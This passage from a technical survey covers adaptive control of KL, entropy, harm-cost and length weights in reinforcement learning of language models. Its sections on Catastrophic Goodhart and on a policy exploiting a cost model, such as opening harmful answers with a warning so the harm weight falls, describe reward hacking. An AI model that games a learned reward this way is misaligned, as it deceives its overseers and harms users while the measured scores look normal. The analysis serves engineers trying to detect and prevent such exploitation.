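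Another reason is that reinforcement learning usually finds solutions fairly close to the original model anyway, because the policy learns from its own samples. Lambert shows a run with β = 0 in which the KL rose for a while, then levelled off and fluctuated.

Attention has moved from the distance between a model and its reference to the gap between the policy that generates responses and the policy being trained. When a model uses tools over many turns, parts of a response may come from an older version of the policy, and the software that generates text may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it. Lambert argues that this gap is now the main cause of failures. In TMax, instabilities grew beyond 10 turns and were absent below 5. Newer methods estimate the gap for each token and leave a token out of the update if its gap is too large. They are closer in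 purpose to PPO's original limit than to Ziegler and colleagues' controller, and they have no weight to adjust.

Runs are harder to compare without the controller, which gave each one the same KL budget. With a fixed β, a difference in reward may only mean that one policy moved further from the reference. Researchers can partly correct for this by plotting reward against KL and comparing runs at equal KL.

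### What a held KL guarantees

Holding the KL divergence from the reference model at a set value limits how common a rare behaviour can become. If a behaviour appears in one in a million of the reference model's responses, it can appear in at most about 48% of the policy's responses at 6 nats, and at most about 1.2% at 0.1 nats. The limit applies equally to good and bad behaviours, so a rare bad behaviour can still become common at 6 nats.

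Ziegler and colleagues saw this by accident when a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the KL penalty kept pulling the model towards natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. The KL penalty worked as designed and kept the text fluent, which made it worse than gibberish.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a policy can be useless even when its KL divergence from the reference model is close to zero. They write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. The result depends on the error being heavy-tailed, which means the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

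Suppose a policy copies the reference except that it raises the probability of responses with an error above t to 5/t. This adds at least about 5 points to the average score. If the reference produces such responses with probability q, much smaller than 5/t, the KL is roughly (5/t) · ln(5/(tq)). The table compares a heavy tail, q = t⁻³, with a light one, q = e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
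|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 4.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0001 | 5.00 |

When the score has a heavy tail, the same gain in average score requires less and less KL divergence as the high-scoring responses become rarer and more extreme. The policy still draws nearly all its responses from the reference model's distribution, so if true quality has a light tail, average quality barely changes.

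The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed β is more likely to increase both score and KL. They are more worried about a controller that holds KL at a finite target, as Ziegler and colleagues' does. They argue that once the average score is high, a policy can increase it further at the same KL by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting ordinary responses get worse. They base this argument on an informal model with three adjustable quantities and present it as likely rather than proven.

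The evidence from real reward models is reassuring so far. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models on random token sequences, and one of them also on 16,000 responses from a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, which implies light tails, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for unusually high-scoring sequences. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model and would gain only about 0.02 points. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and other reward models may behave differently.

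A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the heavy-tailed case. But bounding can be harmful. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose capped rewards leave it no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

If the reward model's error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then lowering β makes the quality of the best policy grow without limit. Light tails alone don't guarantee this, and real errors probably do depend on quality. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad responses accurately but makes large errors on average ones. The highest scores then go mostly to average responses that the model happens to overrate, and stronger optimisation selects more of them. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found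 true quality falling as KL grew. A trainer who holds KL at a set point therefore still needs people to rate new responses during the run, especially the highest-scoring ones.

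## Holding the randomness of a policy at a target

A policy can stay close to its reference model and still lose all its randomness. If the reference picks one of two words 80% of the time and the policy always picks that word, the KL divergence is only 0.22 nats, but entropy has fallen from 0.50 nats to zero. Trainers who want a policy to keep trying alternatives therefore often control its entropy directly.

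### Why entropy collapses

Reinforcement learning makes successful actions more likely, and the policy usually prefers many of these actions already. For a simple policy that stores a separate score for each action, Yang and colleagues use this approximation for the change in entropy from one update:

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\; \pi(a)\,A(a)\big)$$

where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the advantage of action a. Suppose a policy picks one word 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, and only one of them earns a reward of 1. If the common word is correct, entropy falls by 0.071η. If the rare word is correct, entropy rises by the same amount, and it keeps rising until the two words are equally likely. A pretrained model's likeliest words are usually good ones, so its entropy mostly falls.

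A policy can hardly learn once its entropy is near zero. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that the size of the reward gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for training reasoning models, samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. If all the responses are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy doesn't change.

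Too much entropy is also harmful. In one of Shen's runs, entropy rose sharply partway through training, and the responses grew longer and repeated reasoning without improving the score.

The speed of the collapse depends on how the run uses its data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on batches of 64 prompts. With one gradient step per batch, entropy declined gradually and test scores kept improving. With two or four steps, entropy soon fell almost to zero and the scores stalled. Training with one step per batch is *on-policy*, but any further steps are *off-policy* because the responses came from a slightly older version of the policy. The old data seem to matter more than the smaller batches per step, because on-policy runs with only 16 or 32 prompts per batch did not collapse.

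### Soft actor-critic's temperature

The older standard for controlling entropy, soft actor-critic (SAC), comes from robotics. It adds the policy's entropy to the reward, multiplied by a weight α called the temperature. Because α multiplies a bonus rather than a penalty, it has to rise when entropy is too low. Like any fixed weight, a fixed temperature has to match the scale of the reward.

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, replaced the fixed temperature with a constraint on average entropy:

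$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln \pi(a \mid s)] \ge \bar H$$

where s is the situation and H̄ is the set point. Gradient descent on the matching loss gives the update

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k - K_I\,(H_k - \bar H)$$

This is the standard integral rule with the sign reversed, although Haarnoja and colleagues apply it through Adam. They constrain the average entropy across situations rather than forcing entropy to one value everywhere, because a robot should explore where the best action is unclear and act decisively where it is obvious.

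SAC sets the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for a simulated robot with six joints to control. Entropy can be negative here because the actions are continuous. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has an entropy of ln w, so −1 nat per dimension corresponds to a width of about 0.37 in an action range from −1 to 1. With this rule, SAC performed well on all the simulated tasks it was tested on, without a separate search for each task's temperature.

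The target is only a rule of thumb, and it depends on the units of the actions. If the code expressed the same actions on a scale from −10 to 10, entropy would be 2.3 nats higher per dimension, so the same target would require behaviour ten times as precise. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) adds that the best entropy changes during training, because the need to explore should shrink.

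Entropy also tends to settle at the minimum rather than stay above it. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) describes how the temperature falls whenever entropy is above the minimum, which allows entropy to fall too. Haarnoja and colleagues expected this, because the policy with the highest reward usually has no randomness when the robot can observe everything relevant.

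### Why a fixed bonus fails in language models

He et al. tried five fixed entropy bonuses on a 7-billion-parameter model, with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.01. Entropy still fell towards zero with the smallest coefficient, but with the other four it eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed, sooner with larger coefficients. The right coefficient also depends on the data. At 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one set of maths problems and rose steadily on another.

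Part of the trouble is the size of the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, and a language model may have more than 100,000 of them. Suppose a model gives one good token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 100,000 useless tokens. Its entropy is 0.17 nats, about the same as if it chose between two good tokens with probabilities of 96% and 4%. An entropy bonus rewards both models about equally, but the first would produce at least one useless token in nearly every 1,000-token response.

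Shen derives a bound on how much reward the policy can lose to the bonus. With a coefficient of λ, responses of T tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens and N optimal responses, the part of the bound that more training cannot remove is

$$\lambda\,(T \ln V - \ln N)$$

The possible loss is therefore largest when responses are long and few of them are optimal. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

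A coefficient that works at first can also stop working. When Shen trained a model using GRPO with a constant bonus, entropy was stable early on, but after about 200 steps it fluctuated drastically and performance levelled off.

### Keeping a clamped entropy inside a band

Shen's alternative, AEnt, uses a "clamped entropy" measured over only the likelier tokens. The code drops the least likely tokens and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 before calculating the entropy. It dropped 33% in one experiment and 25% in another. If these are shares of the vocabulary, a model with 150,000 tokens would keep about 100,000 at the 33% setting, and ln V would fall only from 11.9 to 11.5. The bound above would then explain little of the benefit, and Shen offers no separate theory for the clamped version.

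AEnt also adjusts the coefficient to keep the clamped entropy H̃ between a lower and an upper limit:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}(\lambda_k - K_I\, e_k,\; \lambda_{\min},\; \lambda_{\max})$$

The error e is zero when H̃ is inside the band, H̃ minus the lower limit when it is below, and H̃ minus the upper limit when it is above. This is integral control with a dead zone. The clip also prevents windup because it applies to the stored coefficient.

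For a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, the band was 0.15 to 0.24 nats and K_I was 0.002. The coefficient started at 0.002 and had to stay between 0.0006 and 0.009. If the clamped entropy fell to 0.05, the coefficient would rise by 0.0002 per update and double after ten updates. The controller is weaker when entropy is too high, because it can reduce the bonus but cannot make it negative, so reward learning has to bring entropy down.

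Across six maths benchmarks, this model averaged 45.0% with plain GRPO, 45.2% with a fixed bonus and 46.8% with AEnt. A second model, already trained to reason, averaged 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%. When Shen kept the clamped entropy but held the coefficient constant, the scores were about the same as with the adaptive coefficient, so the gain in accuracy probably comes from clamping. The controller kept entropy and response length from growing out of control, which reduces the compute needed to run the model.

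### Skywork-OR1's switch

He and colleagues use a cruder rule for their Skywork-OR1 models. A stored coefficient c starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after every update with entropy below the target of 0.2, and falls by 0.005 after every update with entropy above it. The bonus itself has an on/off switch:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k \le 0.2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The switch matters because the steps in c are large. A constant coefficient of 0.005 was one of the four that ended in collapse, and c can reach this value after a single update. The switch removes the bonus as soon as entropy is back above the target.

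The published formula for c has no floor, which could cause windup. After 100 updates above the target, c would be −0.5. When entropy then dropped below 0.2, the bonus would become a penalty and push entropy lower still. He and colleagues define the coefficient as non-negative, so their code presumably stops c at zero. Anyone who copies the formula would need to add that floor.

In the run with four gradient steps per batch, the controller prevented the collapse and raised test scores, but entropy remained unstable. He et al. suspect that the bonus makes many unintended tokens more likely, and they advise against using it with so many steps. With one or two steps, entropy was acceptably stable.

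They also tested *clip-higher*, which relaxes PPO's limit on how far an update can raise a token's probability. With a suitable limit, this slowed the loss of entropy and improved scores without any feedback, but entropy still fell faster than in on-policy training.

### Reweighting successes and failures

EntroPIC, the method of Yang and colleagues, doesn't add a bonus. It changes how much successful and unsuccessful samples count in the loss:

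$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[w\,A\,\ln \pi\big], \qquad w = \begin{cases} 1+\alpha & \text{if } A > 0 \\ 1-\alpha & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

A PI controller sets α from the entropy error e, which is measured entropy minus the target:

$$\alpha_k = K_P\, e_k + K_I \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} e_i$$

By default, K_P is 1, K_I is 0.01 and the target entropy is 0.1 nats. When entropy is too high, α is positive and successes count more. When entropy is too low, α is negative and failures count more. At α = 1 the policy learns only from successes, and at α = −1 only from failures. The controller can raise or lower entropy, whereas a bonus with a floor at zero can only raise it.

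The corrections are usually small. If entropy drops to 0.05, the proportional term sets α to −0.05, so failures count 1.05 times and successes 0.95 times as much as usual. The integral term adds −0.0005 per update, so it takes 100 updates to match the proportional term.

The code clips α to between −1 and 1 but does not limit the running total. With a target of 0.1, entropy can be at most 0.1 too low, so the integral term would need at least 1,000 updates to reach −1. Windup is more likely when entropy stays far above the target. The description in the paper's appendix, in which α increases when entropy decreases, contradicts the formula. A controller built that way would amplify every drop in entropy, so engineers should follow the formula instead.

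The method relies on the idea that learning from successes lowers entropy and learning from failures raises it. Yang and colleagues offer a proof, but they assume that every action has the same positive advantage. In the 80/20 example, the idea is wrong. When the common word is correct, 80% of the push towards it comes from failures, because each sample of the rare, wrong word changes the policy a lot. Setting α to −0.5 to raise entropy would instead make entropy fall 30% faster.

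The final version of EntroPIC avoids this problem by reweighting only tokens with a probability above 95%. Its on-policy loss is

$$L = L_{\text{PG}} - \alpha \sum_{\pi(a \mid s) > 0.95} |A|\, \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

where L_PG is the ordinary policy-gradient loss. The added term uses the size of the advantage but not its sign. A positive α therefore makes likely tokens even likelier, whether the response succeeded or failed, and this lowers entropy. A negative α does the opposite.

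Yang and colleagues give other reasons for reweighting only likely tokens. Changing the weights of unlikely tokens can move entropy abruptly, and unlikely tokens are harder to define because the definition depends on the sampling settings. They also found that leaving likely tokens out of training affected entropy more than leaving out unlikely ones. Training was more stable when they reweighted only tokens above 95% than when they reweighted all tokens or those above 50%.

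### Is proportional control enough on-policy?

Yang and colleagues state two theorems about convergence. On-policy, proportional control alone should bring entropy to the target. Off-policy, proportional control leaves a steady-state error, which the integral term is needed to remove.

The on-policy proof writes the change in entropy per update as

$$\Delta H = C_0 + C_1 e, \qquad C_1 < 0$$

where C₀ is the drift when α is zero. It then sets C₀ to zero, on the grounds that when entropy has stabilised, the error and α are both zero. But this assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. If C₀ is not zero, the error settles at −C₀/C₁, which is the usual gap left by proportional control.

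Yang and colleagues' own experiment contradicts the assumption. Without control, entropy in their on-policy run kept falling, so C₀ was negative, and under proportional control entropy should settle below the target. The off-policy proof includes a drift term, which comes from the mismatch between the policy that generated the responses and the policy in training, and it finds this kind of gap. The two theorems differ because the other proof leaves drift out.

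The on-policy gap may still be too small to notice if the drift is slow. Off-policy drift is faster, and only the full PI controller held the target in the off-policy experiment. An integral term is sensible in both cases, and the default settings already include one.

### Accuracy with and without control

Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with 512 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. The off-policy runs split each batch across four gradient steps. The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks, and the share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts.

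| Training | Method | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Initial model | 45.5 | 68.3 |
| On-policy | GRPO | 55.2 | 73.2 |
| On-policy | Skywork-OR1's adaptive coefficient | 56.9 | 75.2 |
| On-policy | EntroPIC | 58.7 | 77.0 |
| Off-policy | GRPO | 49.3 | 69.4 |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, P only | 52.2 | 72.2 |
| Off-policy | EntroPIC, PI | 54.7 | 73.2 |

In on-policy training, GRPO's entropy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps and its performance then declined, while EntroPIC kept improving. Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and NSR protect entropy in off-policy training without holding it at a set point, but on-policy they made it rise out of control. This suggests that always pushing entropy in the same direction can be as harmful as not controlling it.

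EntroPIC's lead over the adaptive coefficient is harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues ran the rival methods with their published default settings, so the adaptive coefficient presumably had a target of 0.2, while EntroPIC's was 0.1. In a separate test, EntroPIC scored 56.3% with a target of 0.2, slightly below the adaptive coefficient's 56.9%. The lower target may therefore explain the lead as well as PI control does. At its usual target of 0.1, EntroPIC scored 57.4% in the same test, compared with 58.7% in the main table. That test stopped after 2,000 steps, whereas the main table reports each method's best checkpoint, so such choices can shift the result by more than a point. The main table also gives only one figure per setting, with no spread over seeds.

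The off-policy comparison between P and PI control is more direct evidence for the integral term, because both versions reweight samples in the same way. However, off-policy PI control scored slightly below on-policy GRPO with no entropy control. If it is practical to take only one gradient step per batch, doing so may help as much as adding a controller.

Yang and colleagues also report that EntroPIC's responses contained more words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which they take as a sign of exploration and self-checking. But their example shows that more varied text is not necessarily better reasoning. The problem, from a competition, asks for the sum of three values of k. The model's response gives the values as 46, 72 and 122, which add up to the correct answer, 240, but the actual values are 8, 32 and 200. The reward depends only on the final answer, so training would reinforce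 the whole response.

### Choosing the target

A higher target spreads the model's attempts over more solutions, at some cost to the average attempt. Yang and colleagues trained with three targets for 2,000 steps each:

| Target (nats) | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.4 | 72.5 |
| 0.2 | 56.3 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 56.0 | 75.5 |

A low randomness target suits a model that will answer each question once, while a higher target suits a system that can generate many answers and check them, for example by running tests on candidate code.

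Targets do not transfer well between setups. Yang and colleagues used 0.1 with a sampling temperature of 0.6, 0.3 with a temperature of 1, and 0.4 for a reasoning model that writes much longer responses. The sampling temperature sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities and is unrelated to the α in SAC. Part of the difference between targets arises because temperature changes the measured entropy. A model that splits 80/20 between two words at a temperature of 1 splits about 91/9 at 0.6, so its entropy drops from 0.50 to 0.30 nats even though the model is the same. Shen's bands are not comparable with entropy measured at either temperature, because they apply to clamped entropy.

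A reasonable starting target is the model's entropy before training, measured with the run's sampling settings. Yang and colleagues did this in the test at a temperature of 1, where entropy started at about 0.3, and EntroPIC beat GRPO by about four points. They acknowledge that someone still has to set the target by hand and adjust it to the model and task. They also say that EntroPIC may help little when on-policy training already keeps entropy stable.

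It is less clear that entropy should stay constant. An on-policy run by He and colleagues with no entropy control lost entropy slowly, yet after 2,700 steps it scored 69.2% and 53.3% on two sets of competition problems, close to the 70.2% and 54.6% of their released 7-billion-parameter model. A slow decline may simply mean the model is becoming more certain of good answers. The comparisons with GRPO show that holding entropy constant is better than letting it collapse, but not that it is better than lowering it gradually.

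EntroPIC's formula allows the target to change over time, although Yang and colleagues keep it constant within each run. A useful experiment would compare a run held at 0.1 nats with one whose target falls from 0.3 to 0.1 nats. Both would end with the same entropy, so a difference in accuracy would reflect exploration earlier in the run.

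## Controlling several reward terms at once

Language models are often trained on several reward terms at once, such as a helpfulness score from one model, a harm score from another, and a token count. An engineer can give each term its own weight and set point. But some of the scores come from learned models that the policy can exploit, and changing one weight also affects the quantities that the other weights are supposed to control.

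### A harm limit in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied constrained reinforcement learning to training on human feedback. Their crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or harmful across 14 categories. The workers agreed more often this way (69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety) than when they gave a single overall preference (62%). From these data, Dai and colleagues trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones.

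The goal was for every response to have a cost of zero or less, but training could only enforce a limit on the average cost, which was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. As with a robot's average cost, the average can hide bad cases. If 80% of responses have a cost of −5 and 20% have a cost of +5, the average is −3, so the policy meets the stricter limit even though one response in five is harmful.

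The weight on the cost follows an unusual rule:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\, e_k$$

where α is the step size and e is a moving average of the cost minus the limit. The extra λ on the right comes from taking the gradient with respect to ln λ, and it makes a small weight very slow to change. With α at 0.01 and the cost stuck at 1 over the limit, the weight takes about 900 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, but only about 90 more to rise from 1 to 10. A policy that has been safe for a long time could therefore become harmful well before the weight reacts. The multiplicative rules discussed earlier take the same time for each tenfold increase.

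Dai and colleagues also need to keep the model near its reference as λ changes. They divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so a KL penalty attached only to the reward would lose 90% of its strength at λ = 9. They attach half the penalty to the reward and half to the cost, which keeps its coefficient at β/2 for any λ.

In the first round, the weight fell once the smoothed cost met its limit, which shifted the emphasis back to helpfulness. After three rounds, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 53.08% for the original 7-billion-parameter model. Both human raters and GPT-4 also found the final model more helpful. The controller accounts for only part of this improvement, because each round also added new labels, and the last two added prompts that researchers had written to elicit harmful responses.

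The comparison with fixed weights better isolates the controller's effect. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive weight, according to GPT-4. A better fixed weight might lie between 2 and 5, a range they did not test. The published formula for the fixed-weight runs also does not divide by 1 + λ. If those runs kept β at 0.1, the KL penalty relative to the other terms matched Safe RLHF's at a weight of 1 but was about 50 times weaker than Safe RLHF's at a weight of 100. Some of the damage at high weights may therefore have come from the policy drifting too far from its reference.

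### When the policy exploits the cost model

Like a reward model, a cost model becomes unreliable when training optimises against it too strongly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), using a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of humans. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how small flaws turn into systematic exploitation.

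A feedback-controlled weight can also make the policy more harmful when the policy exploits an error in the cost model. Suppose that the average cost has settled at its limit of 0 and the cost model is accurate. The policy then learns that opening a harmful answer with a warning lowers the measured cost by 2, even though the rest of the answer is the same. The measured average falls to −2, so the controller lowers the weight. With less weight on harm, the helpfulness reward pushes the policy towards fuller answers to harmful requests until the measured average returns to 0. The true average is now 2. The measured cost and the weight both look normal, and the lower weight even seems to show that the limit has become easier to meet.

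The same trick would do less damage under a fixed weight. If the warning lowers every measured cost by the same amount, it doesn't change which content scores best, so the true cost stays at 0. Under the controller, that constant error in the cost model leads to extra harm. Real exploits probably also weaken the link between content and measured cost, which would increase harm under a fixed weight too.

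The incentive to find such tricks is strongest when the weight is high. At λ = 2, lowering the measured cost by 2 is worth 4 points of reward, while at λ = 0.1 it is worth 0.2. An engineer should be suspicious when a high weight suddenly falls without a loss of reward, and have people or an independent model judge fresh responses before letting the weight fall further.

Dai and colleagues' final result does not show this failure, because crowdworkers, not the cost model, measured the 2.45% harm rate. Retraining the cost model each round on responses from the latest policy probably helped, because the new labels cover any exploits the policy has learned. The cost model's accuracy at separating safe from harmful responses fell from 95.6% in the first round to 84.5% in the second, perhaps because the remaining harmful responses were harder to recognise.

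### Set points for imperfect rewards

A reward term can also have a set point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) look for the value of each reward beyond which further gains lower true quality. They call this value the *proxy point* and train the policy to reach it but not exceed it. Unlike the weight on a cost, the weight on a reward term rises when the reward is below its set point.

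They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and another measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose at first and then fell.

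The two rewards are correlated, so the best pair of values differs from the two proxy points found separately. Moskovitz and colleagues found this pair by fitting a surface to the quality scores from all their runs and taking its highest point. Training towards this joint point gave better results than training towards the separate ones. Lowering the set points by 10% made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner, while raising them by 10% pushed the rewards past their useful range.

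The formulation that worked best minimises the KL divergence from the original model while holding both rewards at exact targets. Treating the targets as minimums worked almost as well, but one of the rewards drifted above its proxy point. Maximising the rewards while capping them did worse, which Moskovitz and colleagues attribute to instability. This is plausible because the objective keeps pushing each reward against its cap.

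The comparison with fixed weights is fair in one respect, because the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. They tuned the fixed weights for a particular run length, and when training lasted three times as long, the controlled version was more stable. The study covers a small model with only two rewards, and no humans rated the results.

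They also tried to find the set points during a single run, using a search algorithm that periodically measured quality and proposed new ones. This saved a lot of computation, but they warn that the range of reasonable set points was small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

If no quality measure is available, an engineer can base the target on the range of scores that seems achievable. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) requires the policy to close 70% of the gap in helpfulness between a reference policy and a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response. If these score 2 and 12, the target is 9. This target is reachable, at least on the training data, but it could still be past the proxy point because both ends of the range come from the learned reward.

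Moskovitz and colleagues pass each stored value through a function that keeps the resulting weight between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for exact targets. They found that momentum made the weight "sticky", so it stayed high for too long after the policy had met its target. The function may contribute to this because it limits the weight but not the stored value, which causes the same windup that occurs when code caps only the weight. With a standard sigmoid, for example, a stored value of 5 gives a weight of 0.993 and has to fall to about 1.4 before the weight drops to 0.8.

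### Alternatives to the learned multiplier

Later work on alignment mostly keeps Dai and colleagues' harm limit, but researchers disagree about how to enforce it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that also handle images. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts the idea to direct preference optimization, starting from a model trained with a fixed weight of 2 and adjusting the weight for only 20 steps. The weight rose while the cost was over its limit and fell afterwards. Looser limits gave more helpful but more harmful models. Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models provided the scores, so the test would be unlikely to show whether training had exploited those models.

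*L3Ms* (2024) reports that learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, and uses log barriers instead. A log barrier adds t·ln(d − C) to the objective, where C is the average cost, d is its limit and t is a small constant. This has the same effect as a weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{d - C}$$

With t = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 when the cost is 1 below the limit and 1 when it is 0.1 below. The weight depends only on the present cost, so it can't wind up. But if the task needs a weight of 0.5, the cost settles 0.2 below the limit, and the policy gives up a little reward. A plain barrier must also start from a policy that already meets the limit. In a test with helpfulness and harmlessness targets, the barrier method met the targets and did better on the main task than learned multipliers, though more tuning might have helped the multipliers.

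*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) uses fixed weights for soft preferences and learned weights for firm constraints, with optimistic updates to make the final policy converge.

Another objection is that the limit applies to an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no guarantee about how likely the finished model is to meet its limit. For example, if the measured average cost has a standard error of 0.5, it must be about 0.8 below the limit to give 95% confidence that the true average is within the limit. This margin covers sampling error but not errors in the cost model.

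*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it generates text.

### Holding answer length

Length is easier to control than harm because training can count tokens exactly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, limit the average response of a reasoning model to B tokens. Their controller divides the error by the set point and caps the weight at Λ:

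$$\lambda_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda_k + K_I\,(\bar L_k/B - 1),\; 0,\; \Lambda\big)$$

where L̄ is the average length of the latest batch. The policy's reward is r − λc, where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the cost c = max(0, L/B − 1) applies only to the part of a response above the budget. When Liu and colleagues used L/B − 1 without the floor, the policy kept earning a bonus for getting shorter, and its answers became extremely short. The controller still uses the version without a floor, because it needs to know when the average is below the budget.

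If the weight were high enough, a long correct answer would score less than a short wrong one. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues cap the weight at Λ = B/(L_max − B), where B is the token budget and L_max is the longest response that training allows. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1, so even the longest correct answer scores at least zero.

On four mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 51.1% accuracy with 5,176 tokens per answer before this training and 50.3% with 2,462 tokens after it. Ordinary GRPO training also shortened the answers, to 3,484 tokens, probably because responses were capped at about 4,000 tokens during training. Its accuracy was 48.4%. The length controller therefore accounts for a reduction of about 29% beyond ordinary GRPO, rather than the full 52%. Liu and colleagues also prove that the floor in the cost lowers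 the best achievable accuracy by at most B/L_max. That bound is 50 percentage points here, so the experiments are more informative.

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same controller and compares it with a weight fixed at the adaptive weight's starting value.

| Model and target length | Weight | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 33.1 | 15,727 |
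| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | Fixed at 0.1 | 31.5 | 6,635 |
| 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | Adaptive | 33.9 | 5,873 |
| 4B | Before training | 75.5 | 19,553 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | Fixed at 0.2 | 73.5 | 15,953 |
| 4B, 12,000 tokens | Adaptive | 74.6 | 14,428 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | Fixed at 0.2 | 69.9 | 12,072 |
| 4B, 8,000 tokens | Adaptive | 70.1 | 12,042 |

The adaptive weight gave shorter and more accurate answers at two of the three targets and made almost no difference at the third. Li and colleagues tried only one fixed weight per target, so a better fixed weight might have done as well. Answers on these benchmarks were longer on average than the target in every row, although Li and colleagues report that the policy soon met its limit in training. Competition problems need longer answers than the average training problem, so the length the controller holds in training does not carry over to harder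 questions.

The two methods treat wrong answers differently. Li and colleagues give wrong answers a reward of −1 and clip the final reward to between −1 and 1, so the length penalty has no effect on wrong answers. With their maximum weight of 1, a correct answer three times the target length also scores −1. Liu and colleagues' cap prevents a correct answer from scoring the same as a wrong one.

Choosing the target still takes experiments. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several length-control methods and finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming. A limit below that length reduces accuracy, and one far above it has no effect.

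### Holding accuracy while length falls

The engineer can also fix accuracy and let the controller find the length. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) minimises a length budget L while keeping performance above a threshold. The weight λ grows while performance is too low. If R(L) is the performance at budget L, the budget changes in proportion to

$$-\big(1 - \lambda R'(L)\big)$$

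The budget shrinks while λ is small and grows once λ is large enough.

This loop can oscillate in the same way as the earlier one-parameter example, with L in place of x. The friction is λ times the rate at which the performance curve flattens as answers get longer. If performance rises linearly with length, there is no friction, and the budget oscillates around the right value. The policy also needs time to adapt to each new budget, which adds delay.

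A simpler approach adjusts the weight of an ordinary length penalty according to accuracy. *APR* (2026) describes a method by Su and Cardie that bases the weight on the accuracy gap between the policy and a reference model. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists this method among several ways to protect accuracy. *AALC* (2025) instead puts validation accuracy directly into the reward. To hold accuracy at a target, a controller has to raise the length penalty when accuracy is above the target and lower it when accuracy is below. If the controller sums the difference between accuracy and the target over time, it also needs a cap to prevent windup.

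### Normalising each reward

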